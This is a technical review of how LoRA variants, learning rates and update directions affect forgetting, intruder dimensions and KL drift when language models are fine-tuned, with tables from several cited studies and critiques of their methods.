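| MiLoRA | 0 | 1 | 2 |

PiSSA's step is three times as large as OLoRA's because the leading singular value is 3. PiSSA and MiLoRA both follow the mixed parts of the gradient, which rotate the leading directions, so comparing them does not cleanly separate the effect of reusing those directions from the effect of leaving them alone.

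### Learning and forgetting in supervised fine-tuning

In *Least but not Last*, Quercia, Bangun and colleagues (2026) extended PiSSA and MiLoRA to any consecutive block of components. They tuned an image classifier pretrained on ImageNet on 11 smaller datasets, training 32 of the 768 components at a time, and measured how much accuracy it lost on ImageNet. The table gives averages over six of the datasets.

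| Components trained | Accuracy on the new task (%) | ImageNet accuracy lost (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LoRA | 90.8 | 10.7 |
| 1–32 (PiSSA) | 90.8 | 7.9 |
| 129–160 | 91.1 | 3.2 |
| 257–288 | 91.1 | 3.2 |
| 513–544 | 91.2 | 3.5 |
| 737–768 (MiLoRA) | 91.1 | 4.6 |

Accuracy on the new tasks is almost the same across methods, so their forgetting can be compared almost directly. The middle blocks led to the least forgetting, and PiSSA led to more than twice as much. But ordinary LoRA, which starts in random directions, led to even more forgetting than PiSSA.

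All the runs used the same learning rate and up to 200 passes through the data. With longer training, accuracy levelled off while the gap in forgetting between the middle blocks and the two extremes widened. Stopping each run as soon as it reached a target accuracy might therefore narrow that gap.

Quercia and colleagues also tuned Llama 2 7B, training 128 of 4,096 components at a time. They measured drift as the cross-entropy between the base model's token predictions and the tuned model's. If they used the base model's full probabilities, this equals KL(base ‖ tuned) plus a constant, so only differences between rows are meaningful.

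| First component trained | Learning rate | Maths accuracy (%) | Maths drift | Common-sense accuracy (%) | Common-sense drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (PiSSA) | lower | 39.5 | 3.26 | 84.2 | 3.24 |
| 1 (PiSSA) | higher | 21.3 | 7.23 | 82.4 | 3.64 |
| 1,025 | higher | 42.8 | 3.84 | 84.6 | 3.17 |
| 2,049 | higher | 42.5 | 3.64 | 84.5 | 3.14 |
| 3,073 | higher | 43.0 | 3.61 | 84.4 | 3.14 |
| 3,969 (MiLoRA) | higher | 32.0 | 5.00 | 84.3 | 3.21 |

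At the higher learning rate, the maths scores of PiSSA and MiLoRA varied by more than 20 points between runs, while the middle blocks trained stably. At its own lower rate, PiSSA drifted less than the middle blocks but also learned less, so the maths results don't show which is more conservative.

The common-sense runs are easier to compare because all but one scored between 84.2% and 84.6%. The middle blocks drifted about 0.1 less than PiSSA at its lower rate and 0.04 to 0.07 less than MiLoRA. So among runs that learned about equally well, avoiding the leading components reduced drift only slightly in this language model.

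Quercia and colleagues also deleted single components from the untuned image model. Deleting a leading component reduced ImageNet accuracy most, and the damage shrank steadily as the deleted component got weaker. MiLoRA trains the weakest block but did not forget least, so forgetting depends on more than which block is trained. Training the weakest block altered the leading components more than training a middle block did.

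This is possible because the mixed parts of the gradient connect the trained block to the leading directions. MiLoRA may be especially prone to it because its matrices contain the square roots of small singular values, so they start out very small. The Adam optimiser moves every entry by a similar amount whatever the size of its gradient, so a few steps could turn these matrices in almost any direction. This would fit the earlier report that adapters that started in trailing directions soon moved back into the leading subspace.

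The original OLoRA lost far more ImageNet accuracy than any of these, an average of 36 points over all 11 datasets. But it uses a different factorisation, QR, whose first directions depend on the order of the matrix's columns rather than its singular values, so its result provides little evidence about the leading directions.

### Tuning the learning rate removes much of the difference

*Learning Rate Matters* (Lee, Ko and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary LoRA with nine variants, each over a wide range of learning rates. The table shows accuracy for Gemma 3 1B after supervised training on maths problems, with a batch size of 64.

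| Learning rate | Ordinary LoRA | PiSSA | MiLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00002 | 9.1% | 13.7% | 11.3% |
| 0.0011 | 19.8% | 15.5% | 17.9% |
| Best for each method | 20.5% | 20.7% | 20.0% |

A researcher who tested only the lowest learning rate would conclude that PiSSA learns much better than LoRA, but testing only 0.0011 would lead to the opposite conclusion. Across the other models and tasks, the methods' best scores were usually within one or two points of each other. Lee and colleagues examined 64 earlier papers on LoRA variants and found that 46 used a fixed learning rate.

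The choice of directions may still have a small effect at low rank. With its best learning rate, PiSSA scored up to 1.7 points below LoRA on maths at ranks of 32 or lower, and slightly above it at ranks of 128 and 256.

On Qwen3 0.6B, PiSSA's best learning rate was about ten times lower than LoRA's. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the curvature of the loss at the start of training, which was about ten times higher for PiSSA. But this curvature is taken with respect to the entries of B and A, so it depends on how large those entries are. Doubling A doubles the effect of every change in B on the full matrix and quadruples the curvature along B. PiSSA's high curvature could therefore come from its large starting values rather than from greater sensitivity in the leading pretrained directions.

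PiSSA's instability also varies between experiments on the same model. When Lee and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B at rank 128 with a learning rate of 0.0011, PiSSA still scored 27.8% on maths and 26.9% on code, while every other method collapsed on at least one of the two.

These experiments measured accuracy on the tuned tasks, and Lee and colleagues note that some variants might still forget less. Any comparison of forgetting should use each method's best learning rate, because otherwise the differences may only reflect how well each run was tuned.

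### Training only the principal weights

Zhu and colleagues tested how the location of weight updates affects RLVR by freezing chosen weights of a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model. The table gives the model's average score on four maths tests.

| Weights that could change | Share of weights | Score at step 320 | Score at step 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 57.4 | 58.6 |
| Principal weights | 50% | 53.8 | 55.4 |
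| All except principal weights | 50% | 55.4 | 56.9 |
| Weights closest to zero | 59% | 56.7 | 57.8 |
| Non-principal or close to zero | 74% | 56.2 | 58.4 |
| Random selection | 74% | 55.3 | 56.9 |

The run restricted to principal weights learned the least. Its KL, as noted earlier, rose slowly at least partly because the run failed to learn, so the slow rise is not evidence that reuse is conservative.

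The run was still improving slowly, though. By step 500 it had reached 55.4, the score that training the opposite half of the weights had reached by step 320. It would be fairer to compare the KL values at those two points, where the gains match.

Rounding may explain some of the slowness. The learning rate was 0.000001, and Adam moves a weight by roughly that amount per update. A weight of 0.1 needs about 240 updates in the same direction before its bfloat16 value changes, compared with about 30 for a weight of 0.01. If the model computes with bfloat16 copies of its weights, as is usual, changes to principal weights take longer to have any effect because those weights tend to be large. The run restricted to the weights closest to zero came nearest to full training at step 320, which fits this explanation.

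Principal weights are also a poor proxy for the leading directions, as the previous section explained. TinyLoRA does confine the update to leading directions, and it succeeds on GSM8K, so reinforcement learning can work well inside them, at least on easy maths problems.

### PiSSA's collapse and the size of its steps

Zhu and colleagues also compared PiSSA with ordinary LoRA in RLVR, at three ranks and three learning rates. PiSSA showed no clear advantage, and at the higher learning rates its accuracy often collapsed early. They attribute this to PiSSA pushing updates into the principal subspace, which RLVR normally avoids.

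But PiSSA also takes larger steps. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues prove that its first update is at least σᵣ times as large as OLoRA's in the same subspace, where σᵣ is the smallest singular value PiSSA trains. They report that this value is typically well above 1 in language models. In the toy matrix it is 3, which gives the threefold difference in the table. Adam largely ignores gradient scale, so using it should reduce the factor to about the square root of σᵣ, which would still leave PiSSA with larger steps.

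Zhang, Zhu and colleagues then tested how much the scaling matters. With a constant learning rate, OLoRA's updates caused much less KL divergence per step than PiSSA's, and its reward collapsed later and less severely. Removing the singular values made training in the weakest directions almost as stable as ordinary LoRA. Step size therefore explains part of PiSSA's collapse, but the leading directions still seemed more fragile than the weakest ones.

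The scaling argument does not obviously explain why MiLoRA was unstable. Singular values enlarge the steps only when they exceed 1, and MiLoRA trains the components with the smallest ones. A better explanation may be that its matrices start small and so change direction easily.

The most informative comparison uses a method that Zhang, Zhu and colleagues call LoRA-RLPO. It sets B to zero, as ordinary LoRA does, but fills A with the leading input directions instead of random numbers. A hardly changes early in training, so the update responds almost only to the leading input directions, although it can change the output in any direction. LoRA-RLMO uses the weakest input directions instead. The table shows average scores on five maths tests after 500 steps with a decaying learning rate.

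| Method | Starting directions | Score | Standard deviation across seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA-RLPO | Leading inputs, no scaling | 65.0 | 0.6 |
| LoRA-RLMO | Weakest inputs, no scaling | 63.8 | 1.6 |
| Ordinary LoRA | Random | 62.4 | 3.0 |
| MiLoRA | Weakest, scaled | 51.7 | 1.0 |
| PiSSA | Leading, scaled | 4.6 | 3.3 |

LoRA-RLPO's lead over ordinary LoRA is smaller than the variation between LoRA runs with different seeds. LoRA-RLPO and PiSSA start from the same leading input directions, but LoRA-RLPO scores 60 points higher, a gap far too large to be noise. Those directions alone therefore do not make reinforcement learning collapse. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues conclude that learning in the principal subspace is fragile but not inherently harmful.

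Their theory doesn't explain why LoRA-RLPO should beat ordinary LoRA. They bound the distance between LoRA's result and that of full fine-tuning, and show that the bound is lowest when the rows of A are perpendicular and have length 1. At rank 16 in a 1,536-dimensional space, random rows are already close enough to this to reach the same minimum.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues also report that PiSSA's updates stay concentrated along the leading directions throughout training and MiLoRA's along the weakest. But they measured the whole product BA, which lies entirely along the chosen directions before training begins. They would have to subtract that starting product to find out where training moved the weights, so their result need not contradict the report that MiLoRA-style adapters move back into the leading subspace.

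These results don't measure forgetting. The KL compares the model that wrote the answers with the model after the update, so it shows how abruptly the model changes rather than how far it has moved from its base model.

### Protecting the leading directions

Instead of choosing where training starts, Jin, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning*, let all the weights change but add a penalty to the loss for each matrix:

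λ ‖UₖᵀΔW Vₖ‖²

Uₖ and Vₖ hold the k leading output and input directions of the pretrained matrix, respectively, and the norm is the Frobenius norm. By default, k is 768 and λ is 1. The penalty discourages changes to how the leading input directions map to the leading output directions and does not penalize other changes to the matrix.

Jin and colleagues use the leading directions in place of high-curvature ones, which take more computation to find, and they checked how well the two match. In the first attention layer of three models, the leading block contained 5% of the entries but about 20% of the squared size of the gradients, a common estimate of curvature. That is four times what an even spread would give, so the leading directions are more sensitive than average, but about 80% of the estimated curvature lies outside that block.

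Despite its name, the method does not penalise the mixed parts of the update, which are the parts that rotate the protected subspaces as a whole. The penalty can still limit rotation within the protected block, for example between the 100 strongest directions and the next 668. Jin and colleagues measured rotation for subspaces of up to 512 directions, where the penalty should help, and found less rotation than after ordinary SFT.

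They trained three instruction-tuned models on maths and tested them on six maths benchmarks and six others covering general knowledge, instruction following, safety and truthfulness. The table gives average scores.

| Model | Maths: before | Maths: SFT | Maths: SFT with penalty | Other: before | Other: SFT | Other: SFT with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.6 | 25.7 | 26.0 | 41.6 | 43.3 | 43.4 |
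| Qwen2.5 7B | 36.5 | 37.8 | 39.2 | 54.1 | 52.7 | 53.4 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 26.7 | 25.7 | 26.9 | 47.3 | 41.1 | 42.8 |

In both Qwen models, the penalised runs learned more maths and lost less elsewhere, so they were more conservative than ordinary SFT. The effect is modest. With the penalty, the smaller model still lost 4.6 points on the other tests, compared with 6.2 without it, and gained almost nothing in maths. Llama's average score on the other tests did not fall even without the penalty, so there was no drop to prevent.

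After a further stage of reinforcement learning on maths, the models that had trained with the penalty still scored 1.1 to 1.4 points higher than the ordinary SFT models on the other tests.

Jin and colleagues found that very large values of k held back learning. With k at its maximum, the method becomes an ordinary penalty on distance from the base weights. The best setting was therefore between no protection and protecting everything. But penalising an equally large block of other directions, such as a random one, might help as much, in which case these results would not support protecting the leading directions in particular.

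A model can also be repaired after training by restoring its leading pretrained singular vectors. In the experiments described earlier, *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage* reports that this recovered lost accuracy, and Yu and colleagues found that it hardly hurt their classifiers on the tuned task. If both results held for one model, the rotation caused by SFT would be mostly unnecessary damage. But the experiments used different models and tasks, so they do not show that a single repair can recover the lost accuracy while keeping the improvement on the tuned task.

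A stricter method removes the protected component from every gradient before taking the step. Springer and colleagues argue that such defences give false reassurance. Tuning on harmless data often weakens safety training, yet they calculate that random updates would almost never damage a skill confined to a small subspace. In a model with a billion weights, a random update has on average a millionth of its squared length in any given 1,000-dimensional subspace. They attribute the weakening to the drift described earlier, in which the gradient turns towards the sensitive directions during training.

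This objection applies most directly to methods that choose directions only at the start, such as MiLoRA. It is weaker against a method that removes the protected component at every step, since the weights then cannot move along those directions. But the method has to remove the component from the final update, because Adam's rescaling can reintroduce it after the method projects the gradient. Jin and colleagues' penalty also acts throughout training and grows if the weights drift into the protected block.

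Continuous protection can still fail if the sensitive directions change during training or if the method protects the wrong ones. The leading singular directions may be the wrong ones because they are the same for every skill, while the sensitive directions can differ between skills. Jin and colleagues' measurement also suggests that the leading directions capture less than half of the curvature, even for the training data.

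### A version for preference tuning

Zhu and colleagues did not repeat their frozen-weight or PiSSA experiments with DPO or SimPO, so their evidence on preference tuning is observational. The experiments above suggest how to design an intervention that avoids the main confounds.

Each DPO run could use an update of the form UₖRVₖᵀ, where R is a small trainable matrix that starts at zero. Uₖ and Vₖ would hold leading, middle, weak or random directions, depending on the run. Every run would train the same number of parameters. Its update would not be scaled by singular values and could not leave the assigned directions.

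Each run would still need its own learning rate. The same change to R affects the outputs more when the model's inputs vary strongly along the chosen directions, so a rate that suits one set of directions may be far too high or low for another.

As in the first section's test, researchers would then compare off-target change at the same preference gain, measured here by held-out preference accuracy. If a run never reached that accuracy, that would suggest its directions cannot express the preference.

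## When tuning creates new leading directions

Tuning can also add a new direction strong enough to join the leading ones, rather than reusing them. This differs from strengthening the toy matrix's weak direction until it overtakes the leading one, because that weak direction already existed.

### Intruder dimensions

Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, call such new directions intruder dimensions. To find them, they take the leading output-side singular vectors of a tuned matrix, usually the top ten, and compare each with every singular vector of the pretrained matrix. A tuned vector y is an intruder if

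maxᵢ |cos(y, uᵢ)| < τ

where the uᵢ are all the pretrained vectors, weak ones included, and τ is a cut-off such as 0.5.

The 2 × 2 toy matrix cannot have an intruder, because any vector in a plane has a cosine of at least 0.71 with one of two perpendicular directions. In n dimensions, a vector's largest cosine with n perpendicular directions is at least 1/√n, so it can fall below a cut-off of 0.5 only if n is greater than four. In 4,096 dimensions, a random vector's largest cosine is about 0.06.

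A 16 × 16 diagonal matrix with diagonal entries 16, 15, …, 1 is large enough to show how an update can add a new direction. Its singular vectors are the coordinate axes. Adding the same nonzero number to all 256 entries is a rank-one update along (¼, …, ¼), a direction equally far from every axis.

| Added to each entry | Singular value of the update | Largest singular value afterwards | Leading vector's largest cosine with an axis | Intruder? |
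|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.125 | 2 | 16.2 | 0.98 | No |
| 1.25 | 20 | 29.6 | 0.36 | Yes |

The two updates differ only in strength. The weaker update tilts the old leading vector slightly, while the stronger one replaces it. The leading vector becomes an intruder when the update's strength reaches about 10, well below the matrix's own largest singular value.

The definition can count a tuned vector as new when it only combines leading pretrained vectors. An even blend of five such vectors has a cosine of only 0.45 with each, so it counts as an intruder even though it lies entirely within the leading subspace. *VeFA* (2025) avoids this problem by measuring how much of a tuned vector lies in the span of the leading pretrained vectors. The problem may help explain why Shuttleworth and colleagues found many intruders with PiSSA, which starts from the leading directions.

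### Shrinking and enlarging the intruders

Shuttleworth and colleagues studied RoBERTa-base tuned on six classification tasks and Llama models tuned on maths, code or instructions. Models tuned with LoRA had intruders among their ten leading vectors, except at some high ranks, and fully fine-tuned models almost never did.

To test whether intruders cause forgetting, the researchers multiplied the singular value of the strongest intruder in each matrix by λ. They measured forgetting as the rise in loss on text similar to the pretraining data. The table gives percentage changes relative to the unmodified tuned model.

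| Model and task | LoRA rank | Accuracy, λ = 0.7 | Forgetting, λ = 0.7 | Accuracy, λ = 0.3 | Forgetting, λ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, duplicate questions | 8 | 0.0 | −33.2 | −1.6 | −50.6 |
| RoBERTa, entailment | 1 | −0.6 | −11.0 | −8.3 | −14.5 |
| Llama 2 7B, maths | 16 | −2.7 | −28.2 | −15.0 | −46.5 |
| Llama 2 7B, maths | 256 | +0.5 | −15.5 | −0.1 | −33.3 |
| Llama 2 7B, code | 64 | +0.3 | −4.3 | −5.0 | −12.7 |

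Shrinking the intruders modestly reduced forgetting with little loss of accuracy, though stronger shrinking could lower accuracy considerably at low rank. In RoBERTa, enlarging the intruders by 50% left accuracy roughly unchanged but increased forgetting substantially.

As a control, the researchers shrank a neighbouring pretrained vector with a similar singular value, and forgetting rose. But this moves the weights further from the base model, whereas shrinking an intruder moves them back towards it. A fairer control would shrink the whole update. Under the quadratic approximation, shrinking it by 10% cuts its KL by 19%. Shrinking only the intruders by 10% cut forgetting by 1% to 15%. The experiment shows that intruders cause part of the forgetting, but not that they cause more of it for their size than the rest of the update.

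### The critical strength

Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *The Intruder Threshold*, predict how strong an update must be to create an intruder. They multiply a finished LoRA update by s, so that s = 1 is the model as trained, and expect the first intruder at

s* = θ̄ / (γσ₁(BA))

σ₁(BA) is the largest singular value of the adapter product BA, and γ is LoRA's multiplier, usually α divided by the rank. Together they give the strength of the update's strongest direction. θ̄ is the strength needed to create a new leading direction. If θ̄ is 10, γ is 2 and σ₁(BA) is 4, then s* is 1.25, and the update would have to be 25% stronger to create an intruder.

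θ̄ depends only on the singular values of the pretrained matrix. For a square matrix,

1/θ̄ = the average over i of z₀ / (z₀² − σᵢ²)

where z₀ is slightly larger than the top singular value σ₁, because the formula breaks down at σ₁ itself. Singular values near the top contribute most to the average and so lower the threshold. If almost all the others are near zero, θ̄ is about σ₁. If half are near zero and half are at 80% of σ₁, θ̄ falls to about 0.53σ₁.

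The formula comes from random-matrix theory and assumes that the update's directions are random relative to the pretrained ones. One can compute θ̄ before training, but computing s* also requires the finished adapter or a forecast of its strength.

Xie and Alanwar tested the law on 18 adapters, 14 trained on maths and four on instructions, for seven base models. In each of 9,840 scans, they tried 25 strengths on one adapted matrix and recorded the first that produced an intruder. The law's prediction was within a factor of two of the recorded strength in 82% of cases, averaged over adapters.

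This is weaker evidence than it seems. Giving every matrix its adapter's median measured threshold scores 83%, but requires running the scans first. Using σ₁ in place of θ̄ scores 71% and ranks the matrices slightly better (a rank correlation of 0.72 instead of 0.66).

Other results support the law better. Given one matrix with an intruder at s = 1 and one without, it identifies the one with the intruder 89% of the time on average. A version that combines two estimates of where the top of the spectrum lies was within a factor of two in 98% of cases. That rose to 99.7% on six adapters from outside developers, which were not used to choose that version.

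### From intruders to forgetting

Xie and Alanwar next scaled whole adapters and measured perplexity on Wikipedia text. The table gives the median strength at which intruders appeared in an adapter's matrices, then the perplexity at three strengths.

| Adapter | Median threshold | s = 1 | s = 2 | s = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, maths, rank 256 | 0.65 | 9.7 | 9,092 | – |
| Mamba 2.8B, maths, rank 256 | 1.00 | 9.8 | 14.2 | 2,478 |
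| Llama 3.1 8B, maths, rank 256 | 1.74 | 7.2 | 13.7 | 15,562 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, instructions, rank 16 | 3.80 | 6.7 | 6.8 | 7.8 |

Across 16 adapters, perplexity reached 1.5 times the base model's at 0.8 to 2.3 times the median threshold. A later batch had exceptions, including one Gemma 2 9B adapter that reached that level at 0.28 times its median threshold.

A layer's output changes in proportion to the update's strength, so crossing the threshold does not itself cause a jump in the output. The threshold is better understood as the approximate point where an update becomes as strong as the matrix it modifies. Perplexity may then rise abruptly because the new signal overwhelms the signals that later layers rely on.

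Scaling up an adapter also makes the update larger by every measure, so Xie and Alanwar ran a comparison at equal norm. In the Mistral adapter, scaling only the layers predicted to be above their thresholds raised perplexity from 4.9 to 9,340, while scaling only the layers predicted to be below them raised it to 39.

The reported 240-fold difference is in perplexity, which is the exponential of the average loss per token. The loss rose by about 7.6 in the first condition and 2.1 in the second, a ratio of less than four. In Qwen and Llama, the perplexity effects differed by a factor of only about 1.5. The two conditions also changed different layers, which may differ in sensitivity for other reasons. Location evidently matters when the changes have equal norm, but much less than the 240-fold difference suggests.

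A second equal-norm experiment used synthetic updates to about 24 Qwen matrices:

| Shape and position of the update | Result |
|---|---|
| One random direction | Intruders in every matrix, at about the predicted strength |
| 16 random directions | Intruders at about three times that strength |
| One leading pretrained direction | No intruders at any strength |
| Several leading pretrained directions | No intruders at any strength |
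| One weaker pretrained direction | A new leading singular value, but no intruder |

This experiment counted intruders and did not measure forgetting. Updates along leading pretrained directions never create intruders, but they can still change outputs greatly, as strengthening the toy matrix's leading direction did. An intruder count therefore cannot detect the amplification that makes reuse risky.

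### Keeping the update below the threshold

Xie and Alanwar turned the law into a training rule. It uses one earlier run to estimate how strong the adapter will become, then caps α in each layer so that the update's strongest direction should end at 70% of θ̄. In the rank-256 Mistral adapter, where 91% of matrices had intruders, the rule cut the rise in Wikipedia perplexity by 62%, from 4.71 to 1.77. Perplexity on the maths task improved slightly.

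The benefit came mostly from a weaker update overall, since lowering α uniformly to the same average strength worked about equally well. Halving the learning rate reduced the rise more than the rule did, to 1.12, with similar maths results. In Qwen, whose adapters were already well below their thresholds, the rule changed almost nothing. The law is therefore useful for judging whether an update is too strong, but there is little evidence that its layer-by-layer detail helps.

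### LoRA and full fine-tuning

Full fine-tuning rarely creates intruders because it spreads the update over many directions. In Xie and Alanwar's fully tuned models, the updates used roughly 385 directions in Qwen and 345 in Llama. The strongest component outside the leading pretrained subspace had a median of only 0.5% of the critical strength in Qwen and 0.8% in Llama.

Spreading is probably only part of the explanation. If an update spread over 385 directions were concentrated in one, its strongest component would be at most about 20 times stronger, which here would reach only 10% of the threshold. The updates must also have been small, unless much of their strength lay along the leading directions, which this measurement leaves out.

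Full fine-tuning can forget more than LoRA despite the absence of intruders. Shuttleworth and colleagues found this after training on a single task, even at equal accuracy. But LoRA forgot more when the learning rate was high, and when they trained RoBERTa on six tasks in sequence, merging each adapter into the weights before the next task. Intruders accumulated from task to task, and performance deteriorated most at the lowest ranks.

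*Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports the opposite for BERT tuned on a sequence of tasks. Full fine-tuning lost an average of 19.9 points on earlier tasks, compared with 0.6 for LoRA. But LoRA learned less, with a final average accuracy of 59.5%, compared with 64.5% for full fine-tuning.

LoRA's advantage in forgetting less can disappear when it learns as much as full fine-tuning. In *Collaborative Parameter Learning* (2026), full fine-tuning and LoRA each taught Qwen2.5 1.5B the answers to 168 general-knowledge questions it had got wrong. The model forgot the answers to 188 others with full fine-tuning and 176 with LoRA. On medical questions, LoRA learned two more answers than full fine-tuning and forgot 22 more.

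The learning rate also matters. *Optimizer-Model Consistency* (2026) finds that full fine-tuning at a low enough learning rate can balance learning and forgetting better than LoRA. Comparing them only at the rate that learns best gives the familiar result that LoRA learns less and forgets less. *Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?* (2026) finds that ordinary LoRA forgot the least among adapter methods in nine of 12 settings. In one of the exceptions, LoRA had an unusually high learning rate and forgot the most.

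### What "anti-alignment" means

Trained adapters create intruders at a lower strength than the law predicts, typically by a factor of 1.2 to 1.5. Xie and Alanwar call this an anti-alignment bias. Despite the name, their analysis suggests the cause is not that training steers updates away from the pretrained directions.

Replacing the assumption of a random direction with the measured overlap between the update's strongest component and each pretrained vector closes about half the gap. In the formula, overlap with a pretrained vector lowers the threshold more if that vector has a large singular value. The correction lowers the predicted threshold, so trained updates must overlap with the stronger pretrained directions more than random updates do. Considering all the update's components, since any of them might cross the threshold first, closes about half of the remaining gap. The rest is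 too small for the scans to resolve.

This fits Yang and colleagues' finding that GRPO steps on Qwen overlapped with the leading subspaces more than expected by chance. According to Xie and Alanwar, *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting In LoRA via Mean-Field Attention Dynamics* (Koubbi, Hernandez and Boussard, 2024) also reports adapters aligning with the dominant direction of some attention matrices. An update can partly align with the leading directions and still create an intruder, as long as it matches none of them closely.

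### When an off-principal update stays conservative

These results reconcile two seemingly conflicting findings. Zhu and colleagues found that RLVR, DPO and SimPO models kept their leading subspaces almost unchanged, which suggests that off-principal updates are safe. Shuttleworth and colleagues found that new directions outside the pretrained ones cause forgetting. In the 16 × 16 example, adding the same direction leaves the leading subspace almost unchanged at strength 2 but creates a new leading direction at strength 20. An off-principal update can be conservative only while it is weak relative to the pretrained spectrum.

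However, a weak update is not necessarily harmless. Scaling up the Mistral layers below their thresholds still raised perplexity from 4.9 to 39, though it also pushed some of them past their thresholds. A weak update can also do harm if other prompts use its input directions heavily.

Applying the threshold law to preference tuning is an inference, because no model in either study is listed as preference-tuned, although the training recipes of the six outside adapters are unknown. θ̄ does not depend on the training loss, so the law should carry over if preference updates are about as randomly placed as the tested ones. How strong the leading components of preference updates become is an open question.

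The available evidence suggests that preference-tuning updates can stay far below the size needed to create an intruder. In the main DPO run by Zhang and colleagues, on Qwen2.5-0.5B, the update's largest singular value was 0.0170. Leading pretrained singular values in language models are typically well above 1, so that update would probably have to be dozens of times larger to create an intruder. The small rotations in Zhu and colleagues' DPO and SimPO models are also evidence against intruders in those models, because an intruder among the leading vectors would normally rotate the subspace those vectors span by a large angle.

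Preference tuning at a high learning rate might still cross the threshold. Liu and colleagues found that subtracting the average reward concentrates LoRA updates in fewer directions, and DPO may have a similar effect because it contrasts answers. When an update of a given size is more concentrated, its leading component is stronger and closer to the threshold.

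## Measured KL drift and what it says about forgetting

KL drift directly measures how much the model's answers have changed, which an update's direction and strength do not. Shenfeld and colleagues argue that KL measured only on the new task predicts forgetting. If so, developers could anticipate forgetting without testing old abilities, and an update's direction would affect forgetting only by changing that KL.

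### The KL-forgetting law

Shenfeld and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 3B Instruct on maths, chemistry questions and tool use, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. For each task they trained dozens of models, some with SFT and some with reinforcement learning. In the language tasks, the reinforcement learning used GRPO with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, and no KL penalty. The SFT answers for maths and chemistry came from stronger models. At equal accuracy on the new task, the GRPO models kept nearly all their earlier abilities, while the SFT models lost more of them.

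To look for a predictor of forgetting, the researchers used a network small enough to train hundreds of times. They first trained it to classify clothing and to label handwritten digits by parity, so that any even label was correct for an even digit. They then tuned it on the digits alone and measured how much clothing accuracy it lost. For each candidate predictor, the table shows how much of the variation in forgetting was explained by a quadratic fit.

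| Quantity | Variation explained |
|---|---|
| KL(base ‖ tuned) on the new task | 96% |
| KL(tuned ‖ base) on the new task | 93% |
| Total variation distance on the new task | 80% |
| Change in activations | 52–55% |
| Change in weights | 34–58% |

In the language models, KL(base ‖ tuned) explained 71% of the variance in forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the weaker fit to noise in their estimates of KL and accuracy.

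One of the weight measures used the old task's Fisher matrix. By the earlier quadratic formula, this measure should approximate off-target KL, but it explained only 58%. Such measures usually keep only the diagonal of the matrix, and some updates may have been too large for the approximation to hold. The result is therefore evidence against simple summaries of weight change, but not against the idea that an update's direction matters.

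The researchers also tested the law by changing the training labels. If the base network gives each of the five even labels 18% for some image, and the odd labels 10% in total, training it to answer "0" for every even digit gives perfect accuracy at a KL(tuned ‖ base) of 1.71. Giving each even label 20% is just as accurate, but the KL is only 0.11. When SFT used labels drawn from the accurate distribution closest to the base network's, which the paper calls the oracle, the network forgot even less than with reinforcement learning. SFT on the outputs of a network trained with reinforcement learning matched that network's trade-off. The outputs a model is trained to produce therefore seem to matter more than the algorithm. But new labels also change the weight update, so the test does not separate the effect of KL from that of the update's geometry.

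Some KL is unavoidable if the model is to improve. *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) splits KL(base ‖ tuned) into three parts:

z log(z/α) + (1 − z) log((1 − z)/(1 − α)) + z · KL(correct answers) + (1 − z) · KL(incorrect answers)

Here z and α are the success rates before and after tuning. The last two terms measure how much tuning redistributed probability among the correct answers and among the incorrect ones. Raising success from 50% to 90% requires a KL of at least 0.51, and raising it from 50% to 99% requires at least 1.61. Models that learn more will therefore show more KL even if they make no unnecessary changes. *Denser ≠ Better* assumes the forgetting law, and only for models with equal success on the new task.

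### Does policy gradient find the closest solution?

Shenfeld and colleagues also offer a theorem to explain why reinforcement learning stays close to the base model. They describe policy gradient, the family of methods that includes GRPO, as a repeated two-step procedure:

1. Remove the wrong answers from the current model's distribution and rescale the correct ones. This gives the closest distribution that always succeeds.
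2. Move the model towards that distribution.

By the theorem, this procedure converges to the policy with the lowest KL(tuned ‖ base) among all policies that always succeed. The theorem assumes a finite set of answers, a reward of 0 or 1, and policies that form an exponential family, which neural networks generally do not. It also assumes that the family contains a perfect policy and that every policy in the family gives every answer some probability. These two conditions conflict whenever a wrong answer exists, so the result can hold only as a limit.

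The theorem also requires the second step to be exact, or its errors to have a finite sum. Ordinary gradient steps can violate this. Suppose the base model gives correct answer A 60% of the time, correct answer B 20% and a wrong answer 20%. Among policies with 99% success, the one closest to the base model gives A about 74% and B about 25%, for a KL of 0.18. Gradient ascent on the three logits instead reaches 99% success with A at 90% and B at 9%, for a KL of 0.27, because A's logit grows faster when A is already more common. This policy is still much closer to the base model than one trained by SFT on outside examples that always choose B, which would have a KL of about 1.5 at the same success rate.

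The theorem covers only the prompts in training. It explains low on-target KL, but it doesn't show that low on-target KL protects other abilities.

### The source of the data and the role of bad answers

To find out which feature of reinforcement learning reduces forgetting, Shenfeld and colleagues compared four methods on the chemistry task.

| | Answers from the current model | Answers from other models |
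|---|---|---|
| Correct answers only | 1–0 Reinforce | SFT |
| Correct and incorrect answers | GRPO | SimPO |

Both methods that used the current model's answers forgot less and reached the same accuracy with much lower KL. SimPO behaved like SFT, even though it trains against bad answers. This is the most relevant result for preference tuning because it suggests that a preference loss does not by itself make tuning conservative.

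The comparison between SFT and SimPO is more informative than the one between 1–0 Reinforce and GRPO. When a model trains on its own current answers, subtracting a baseline leaves the average gradient unchanged, so 1–0 Reinforce and GRPO push the model in nearly the same direction on average. The SimPO run differed from typical preference tuning because its pairs contrasted correct and incorrect answers, both from outside sources. Meng and colleagues sometimes had the starting model write the pairs, which this experiment did not test.

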